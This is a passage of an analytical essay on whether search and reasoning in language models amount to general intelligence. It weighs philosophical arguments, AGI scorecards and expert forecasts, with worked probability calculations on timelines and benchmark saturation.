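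The philosopher Ned Block argued against this idea in 1981 by imagining a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and copies out the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

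Nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. Even if each word in a 1,000-word conversation had only two sensible choices, there would be about 10^301 conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. ARC puzzles also have too many possibilities to store, since a single 10 × 10 grid can be coloured in 10^100 ways using ten colours. A system that reliably handles new grids must therefore compute its answers from regularities in the puzzles, though it may have practised many of those regularities.

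Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that intelligent systems solve problems by search, generating candidate solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. On this view, Block's machine is not intelligent because it never searches, while a reasoning model carries out the search that intelligence consists of.

Newell and Simon argued that the amount of search isn't a measure of intelligence. An intelligent system uses knowledge of the problem to avoid most of the search. Someone who looks at 4, 9, 10 and 13 and immediately sees that (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) makes 24 hasn't shown less intelligence than GPT-4 did with its tree search. If a system needs a thousand attempts, it's because it lacks the knowledge to narrow the search. Search is still valuable because it lets a system continue when its knowledge runs out.

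Block's example also mixes two reasons to care about process, which are to predict what a machine will do and to decide whether to call it intelligent. His table covers every possible hour of conversation, so knowing how the machine works wouldn't help anyone predict its replies within that hour. That leaves only whether to call it intelligent, which is a choice of definition. Real tests cover a tiny sample of cases. KataGo beat professionals for years before anyone found the rings of stones that defeat it, and a better understanding of how it judged those rings could have revealed the weakness. So even someone who cares only about a real system's results has a reason to study its process.

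### Who supplies the ideas and the checks

Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote the tests that use disguised block-stacking puzzles, thinks language models are good at generating ideas but poor at evaluating them. He recommends pairing them with outside verifiers that can reject bad plans. He interprets reasoning models similarly, as absorbing some of a verifier's knowledge by training on answers it has approved. On this view, search amplifies human input, because the proposals come from text people wrote and the checks from systems people engineered.

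The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need explicit, symbolic models of the world. In December 2025, he called language models a rehearsal for AGI that would probably never deliver what their developers promised, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). But in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as saying that multiple reports suggested Astra was a genuine advance, and that he felt vindicated because it builds and manipulates symbolic world models.

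Astra's play in the maze game counts against the view that people supply the important parts, because the model worked out the rules and wrote the search program itself. Nobody gave it a search space or told it the goal. People had built the game and trained the model, but mathematicians also learn from other people's books and rely on referees. Every educated person learns from others, so doing so can't by itself disqualify a system.

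Kambhampati's objection is stronger when it concerns help with the specific task, such as AlphaEvolve's scoring programs or the exact conjectures in the Erdős problems. Researchers can measure how much this help contributes by withdrawing it. For example, they can give a model a field of mathematics instead of a conjecture and ask specialists whether any of its results were worth proving. The disagreement is therefore largely empirical, and the answer will differ between tasks.

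### Learning that lasts

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they don't go on learning from the consequences of what they do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel two months later that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

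An ordinary job illustrates their case. A new employee may be nearly useless in her first week and indispensable after a year, because each mistake changes how she works. A model with fixed weights uses the same network on its thousandth attempt as on its first. Searching for longer may help it solve the current problem, but does not by itself make it better at later ones.

Developers can partly make up for a model's fixed weights with written notes. OpenAI describes an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes during long programming jobs and search through earlier parts of the work. A note can record that a particular repair failed, but a thousand such notes may not make the model a better engineer. A direct test would give a model a hundred jobs in one unfamiliar company, then compare its work on the last ten with that of a copy without the notes. If the copy with notes did much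 better and kept improving, the fixed weights would matter less.

It is also unclear whether general intelligence requires lasting learning. In 1957, William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, known as H.M., who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery. His IQ was 112, above average. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, though he could hardly have learned a new profession. The parallel with a language model isn't exact, because he had learned from his own experience until the operation and could still acquire some physical skills afterwards. But the case suggests that lasting learning is more clearly required for employment than for general intelligence.

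### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the idea of general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his claim that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. His example is chess, which he says people play badly because their brains lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. If he is right, people are bad at a kind of search that programs do very well, so large-scale search can't be what makes human intelligence seem general.

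Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but argued that the brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people had invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Hassabis thinks AI models have this theoretical generality too, but he doesn't treat it as sufficient for AGI. In January 2026, he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

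Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answer that with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The same is true of every physical machine, so it can't explain the difference between a person and a pocket calculator. Hassabis's argument has a similar weakness, because an old laptop could also run a universal learning procedure if it had unlimited time and memory. The useful differences between systems lie in what they can learn with realistic resources, which neither argument addresses.

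Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a truly general system isn't feasible, because a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This would follow if every task had to be learned separately, but someone who learns to add columns and carry can do infinitely many sums. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem as well, but it concerns average performance over all possible problems, and the problems people care about share a great deal of structure.

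One proposal is to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. Its proponents prefer it partly because researchers can measure how quickly a system learns a new task, whereas OpenAI's definition would need an ever-growing list of tests. But someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

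LeCun's denial is mostly about the word "general", but it includes an empirical prediction that specialised systems will beat general ones given the same resources. The tiny networks that solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with few resources support this prediction. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a partial counterexample because it solved slightly more of the plain planning tasks than a dedicated planner did, though it probably used far more resources.

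### A scorecard for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its scoring system is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on human ability tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory. The paper scores AI systems on ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

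| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The idea of testing abilities instead of tasks is older than the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues. *AI Evaluation* (2014) discussed the same psychological theory and pointed out that this approach leaves a tester without a clear definition of the tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples for each ability but let testers choose the best tests available at the time. This makes the scorecard harder to train for, but two testers could give the same model different scores.

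The score for on-the-spot reasoning rose more than any other between the two models, as one would expect if better reasoning drove much of the progress, but it can never contribute more than 10 points. The part most like the ARC-AGI-3 games is "adaptation", which requires inferring an unstated rule from feedback. It is worth only 1 point, which GPT-5 did not earn and Astra presumably would. Chollet, by contrast, considers this kind of learning close to the essence of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

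They also warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and none for storing memories would have a severe form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes how the scores combine, using an exponent p that controls how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of their maximum, the standard formula for such an average is

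AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p = 0.5, it scores 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories reduces its overall score to 0%. Raising that score from 0 to 1 out of 10 would raise the geometric mean to 49%. The geometric mean is therefore extremely sensitive to the weakest ability, which may be the one that testers measure least reliably.

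Another difficulty is how to treat workarounds. Companies give models very long contexts to make up for poor long-term memory, and web search to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. They predict that long contexts won't be enough for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. That prediction can be tested, but one of their examples of long-term memory is harder to score. In it, a tester discusses a novel with a model and asks the next day how the novel ended. If the model answers correctly by consulting its notes, the tester has to decide whether it passed.

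*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition behind the scorecard also doesn't say whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it. A system could reach 100 points by answering questions well and still fall short of the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires.

### From new tasks to general intelligence

Suppose Astra solved the hidden games by search and reasoning, and nothing much like them had been in its training. This would show general intelligence only if Astra would do as well on other kinds of task. Its use of search isn't enough to establish that, since universal search is far too slow to use and AlphaGo Zero's search works only for Go. A general system has to propose good solutions and recognise success in many fields. Success at grid games is weak evidence that Astra can do both when negotiating the end of a strike or working out why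 a school is failing.

How much more evidence is needed depends on the definition. On Chen and his co-authors' view, researchers should test more fields, and it hardly matters whether search produced the answers. For Chollet, the games are unusually good evidence because they test learning directly, though only in one format. Sutton and Sutskever could accept good results in every field and still object that the system doesn't keep learning. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age, says there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general".

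Each of the main disagreements combines something that experiments can settle with something that people have to choose:

| Disagreement | What experiments can find out | What people have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome or efficiency | Whether systems that needed vast training fail where examples are scarce | Whether costly learning counts, and which cost to measure |
| Who supplies the ideas and checks | How far performance drops without them | How much help a system may have |
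| Tools and memory | Whether notes still work after months on a job | Whether they are part of the system |
| Which people set the bar | How different groups of people score on the same test | Which group to use |

Whether tools and stored notes should count as part of a model's intelligence can depend on the purpose of the test. They should count for predicting which jobs AI could take over, because an employer won't care where the memory is, but not for finding out whether a model's own network can learn as a brain does.

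The choice of human standard can reverse the verdict. ARC-AGI-3's standard is the median member of the public who finished a level. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, but they explain that 100 points would require mastery of all ten abilities, so many graduates would presumably fall short. Marcus, one of their co-authors, prefers a list of ten requirements from a bet. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of those requirements look more like superintelligence. Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems within the official budget, though most people would solve none. No person has matched the best specialists in every field, so a machine could fail that standard and still be more general than anyone alive.

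## What forecasters have inferred

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that larger versions of existing models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. François Chollet thought that language models couldn't reason about novel problems and that making them larger wouldn't help. Aschenbrenner's argument supported expecting AGI within a few years, but if Chollet was right, there was no trend to extrapolate.

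### From generality to dates

In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, posted that month, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax argued that this dispute affects how soon to expect AGI. If models can't reason in novel situations, and neither making them larger nor adding tools can fix this, AGI needs at least one more breakthrough. If any of those conditions fails, Aschenbrenner's extrapolation becomes much more plausible.

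The evidence for a barrier came from disguised block-stacking puzzles, the ARC puzzles, and a set of problems about planning trips and meetings. The planning problems soon proved to be unreliable evidence. A commenter noticed that one required a 14-day trip with five days in Bucharest, four in London and seven in Reykjavik. Those stays add up to 16 days, so the trip is possible only if each travel day counts as a day in both cities.

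The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had also suggested a less worrying explanation for the failures, which was that the models were merely unreliable and small errors added up over long tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% would raise the chance of completing 15 steps from 46% to 86%, so ordinary improvement could remove what looked like a fundamental limit.

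eggsyntax put probabilities on five claims and revised them that November in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024):

| Claim | June 2024 | November 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models keep improving on block-stacking and ARC | 75% | 100% | Yes |
| A language model alone reaches 85% on ARC before a hybrid system does | 10% | 20% | Arguably yes, with o3 in December 2024 |
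| GPT-5 or Claude 4, with Python and a simple loop, can reach 85% | 60% | 75% | Yes: Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% |
| The generation after that can do so | 75% | 90% | Yes |
| The current architecture, with tools, can do original AI research | 65% | 80% | Disputed |

The November revision was made mainly because o1-preview solved about half of the disguised block-stacking puzzles, where the best earlier result was 4.3%. eggsyntax conceded that o1-preview used far more computation per question than earlier models, but thought this was irrelevant to whether a language model could reason about such puzzles at all.

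The June probabilities for the first four claims add up to 2.2, so eggsyntax expected about two of them to come true. All four did, if o3 counts as a language model working alone when it samples 1,024 answers per puzzle. Because all four claims depend on progress on the same puzzles, one surprise was enough to make every estimate too low, which is weaker evidence of poor judgement than four independent errors would be.

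The fifth claim matters most for timelines and is the hardest to settle. eggsyntax admitted that the claim had no clear test and declined to bet on it at 65%. Both sceptics and believers can cite Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, in which agents managed the engineering but not the research.

eggsyntax later declared the question answered, in an introduction to the series called *General Reasoning in LLMs*. It gives an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will reach AGI, provided that progress doesn't run into a shortage of data or computing power. AGI here means doing the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of people. Part of the reasoning is that models could already do research in invented toy domains, though unreliably, and that their reliability has tended to rise. That is a fair argument about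 toy domains. It is less convincing about real research, where choosing a question may be harder than answering it.

A different objection, from a commenter on the original essay, is that if language models lack some essential ingredient, a smaller system that has it might overtake them, and AGI could then arrive sooner than the trend implies. On this view, the missing ingredient makes the date more uncertain, but not necessarily later.

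### Two sceptics and their records

Thane Ruthenis wrote *A Bear Case* (2025) after o1 and o3 had appeared, already knowing what reasoning models could do. Ruthenis argued that a language model can solve only problems whose solutions are in its training data and problems very similar to them, and that models seem to generalise further because people have a poor idea of what the training data contains. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would make models reliable at particular tasks, but that they would fail outside those tasks and the gains wouldn't spread far beyond fields where answers are easy to check.

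Several of these predictions now look too pessimistic. Ruthenis wrote that game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. With its memory intact, GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people took, which ARC Prize had not expected. Ruthenis also expected other views of AI progress to lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025, but they have gained support.

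The prediction about easily checked fields has held up better. The most impressive results of 2026 were in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Ruthenis had made an exception for mathematics, writing that if models "solved" it, the rest of the forecast might be invalid. Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems is far from solving mathematics, but OpenAI's later results are close enough that someone who accepted the essay in 2025 should be less confident in it now.

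Commenters complained that the observations Ruthenis would accept as disproof were practically AGI already. The complaint is reasonable, since a forecast that can be disproved only when AGI has nearly arrived gives little warning. One reply was that no good intermediate test may exist, because people have repeatedly thought a task, such as chess, required general intelligence, and then a narrow program did it.

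In 2025, Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory behind AIXI, suspected that much recent AI progress was an illusion produced by training for benchmarks. He bet money on this against Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expected much faster progress. The bet used a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Wyeth thought the illusion would become apparent in METR's figures before they reached eight hours.

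METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and Wyeth conceded his bet with Kokotajlo. He wrote that he had expected for a couple of months to lose, but the score still surprised him. He now thinks very short timelines are more likely than not, though he still gives some weight to much longer ones.

The estimate that settled the bet rests on few long tasks. METR's set has 228 tasks, but *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the uncertainty depends largely on tasks near the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and the set has few that long. The upper bound on the true figure is therefore less certain than the lower bound. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a colleague of METR's evaluators, counts 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some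 of the time, but only four reliably.

The length of a task is also a poor measure of its novelty. Writing a compiler for the programming language C would take one person weeks or months, but many C compilers and textbooks about them already exist. An agent that writes one has kept a long project on track, which Ruthenis had doubted was possible, but it may not have needed an unfamiliar idea. The bet Wyeth lost was about how long a task models could complete, so its outcome is weaker evidence about whether they generalise out of distribution.

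He addressed that question more directly in 2025, when he said that no language model had produced a significant original mathematical insight. He said that a proof of a conjecture mathematicians cared about would show him wrong. Astra's proofs of Erdős conjectures appear to meet that standard.

Forecasts about small puzzles were wrong in the same direction. In 2023, Jessica Taylor considered a prompt that asks for a sequence of 20 words containing exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. She thought models might solve it by 2025, but that a similar task that is easy for people would probably remain unsolved. *2025 in AI predictions* records her conclusion that she was wrong and had underestimated reasoning models in particular. Search should help with this kind of task because a model can count the repetitions in a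 draft and try again.

### How long a new paradigm would take

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AGI could still arrive soon even if the sceptics are right that search over what language models have learned can't produce general intelligence.

Alexander relies on *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb for guessing how much longer something will last when its age is the only evidence. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

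t ÷ (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within another nine years and a 25% chance within three. Modern deep learning was 16 years old by Alexander's count, which gives a 25% chance of something as important within about five years. Those dates are close to the forecasts of people who think language models will be enough.

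He adds that a new method would spread faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building larger models, and they already have the computing power for the next method. If language models stopped improving, companies would try the alternatives they had set aside.

The result depends heavily on which advance T is measured from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes test-time compute in 2024. If the next advance only needs to be that important, T is 2 years, and the chance reaches 25% in eight months. The same list has a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, Lindy's Law would have given a 25% chance of the next landmark within three years, but it took 34 years.

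The best reply to Alexander is that a new paradigm would help only if it supplied the missing kind of reasoning. A method as important as the transformer might instead make video generation much cheaper. More than one piece may also be missing. Many people came to expect AGI soon only because language models improved so quickly. If those models can't lead to AGI, that reason disappears, and it is hard to see why another method should succeed within a few years.

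Another weakness in his account is that companies might not notice the stall in progress that he expects to make them switch. Language models could keep improving at everything benchmarks measure without getting closer to general intelligence, and companies would then have little reason to change course.

Some evidence also supports Alexander's side. eggsyntax's essay described a world one breakthrough away from AGI, and o1-preview appeared three months later. The model's gains on the disguised puzzles came from training it to reason, rather than from a much larger model or an outside tool. Many people would call that training a breakthrough. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one debater cites o1 as a sign that leading companies can change their methods when the old ones stop working.

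*Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* addresses the objection that somebody would probably have found a much better method by now if one existed. It concedes that long-overlooked breakthroughs with enormous profit potential are rare, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These examples show that an obvious idea can go unnoticed for years, but not how often this happens, because nobody can list the good ideas that people are still overlooking.

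Even Ruthenis, a firm sceptic about language models, guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away, between 2030 and 2040, and would come from some approach other than scaling up known methods. Many experts expect it later.

### What current forecasts count as AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047 on the same condition.

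The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions with earlier answers, and much of the difference comes from the definitions:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system that passes a form of Turing test, a language puzzle test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system that passes a harder Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
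| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026. A system could meet the first definition and still be useless in most jobs. The second requires some physical skill. The expert panel's definition doesn't, but it covers far more kinds of work. eggsyntax's definition is easier to meet than the panel's, because it requires only performance above most people on most cognitive tasks.

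We can't infer from these three medians how much weight the forecasters gave to generalisation. One expert may answer 2050 because they think language models can't handle novelty, and another because they think companies will be slow to gather the data each occupation requires. The institute has suggested that recent benchmark results show the median expert underestimating progress, though this may be true of benchmarks but not of whole occupations.

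AI Futures, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, makes more use of METR's measurements. Its April 2026 update estimated that task length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. For illustration, if task length started at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every 4.25 months, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in about 16 months, or mid-2027, and a working year (2,000 hours) in late 2028. Extrapolating this way means assuming that generalisation needs no separate treatment, and that whatever lets a model finish a day's work will also let it finish a year's. But a year's work is more likely to contain a problem nobody has solved before.

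Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, tries to state it precisely enough to be proved wrong, and judges it unlikely to come true.

Forecasters can avoid defining intelligence by betting on its effects. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on whether real US GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. It might reasonably want a higher chance, because an extra dollar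 would probably be worth less to its members in a much richer world. A win for Moll and Ho wouldn't show that AI lacked general intelligence, since regulation or a shortage of power stations could also hold growth back.

All these probabilities are less firm than they look. The debater who cited o1 admits that his estimate depends on whom he has talked to recently. After talking to some colleagues, he expects superintelligence in decades, and after talking to others, in under ten years.

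### One forecast worked through

A short calculation shows how the title question enters a forecast. Let s be the probability that search and reasoning, built on the current kind of model, are enough for AGI. Let a be the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 if they are, and b the chance if they aren't. Then

P(AGI by 2030) = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 50%, since a sufficient method might still need more time or computing power, and b is 10%. If s is 40%, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. Raising s to 60% raises the chance to 34%, so a 20-point change in the probability that search is sufficient changes the forecast by 8 points.

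Alexander's argument is about b:

| Chance by 2030 if search is not enough (b) | Forecast with s = 40% | Forecast with s = 60% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 31% | 10 points |
| 10% | 26% | 34% | 8 points |
| 25% | 35% | 40% | 5 points |

The forecast is higher if a new paradigm would come quickly, and the dispute about search then matters less. The dispute is closer to the crux that eggsyntax described for someone who thinks a new paradigm would take decades.

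### What a saturated benchmark should change

Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 might seem to make s nearly certain. But the score has to be compared with what one would expect if search were *not* enough. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if search is enough ÷ chance of this result if it isn't)

If s, the probability that search is enough, starts at 40%, the odds are 2 to 3. If a system would be 95% likely to saturate the benchmark when search is enough and 5% likely otherwise, saturation multiplies those odds by 19 and raises s to 93%. With a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 when search is enough (a) and a 10% chance when it isn't (b), the overall chance rises from 26% to 47%.

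That 5% is hard to defend, because practice on similar games could also produce a high score. If a system without general intelligence had a 60% chance of saturating the benchmark, the same 99.9% score would raise s only to 51%, and the chance of AGI by 2030 only to 31%. A further success on a test in the same style should count for even less, because the same kind of preparation could explain both.

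There is a good argument for a figure well below 60%. In spring 2026, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor). He said this before he knew Astra's score, so he can't fairly dismiss it as meaningless. But progress towards AGI could mean a higher s, or only that models now handle one more kind of task. A few months earlier, ARC Prize (2025) said AGI still needed new ideas, and a high score on its games can't show whether Astra's makers found them.

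The way people choose benchmarks also makes saturation less informative. Testers prefer tasks that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. A benchmark of open-ended work, marked by experts who didn't know whether a person or a machine had done it, would be much harder to pass without general ability. Success on it should therefore move s much further. Few people run such tests because they are slow and expensive to mark.
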